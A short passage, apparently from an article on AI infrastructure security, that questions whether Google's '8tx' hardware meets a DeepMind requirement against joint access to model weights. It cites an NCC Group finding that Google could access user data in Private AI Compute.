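The 8tx may not fully meet the requirement either. NCC Group found that Google as an organization could still access users' data in Private AI Compute, the kind of joint access that DeepMind wanted to rule out for weights. Google hasn't published enough about the 8tx to show that it prevents such access.
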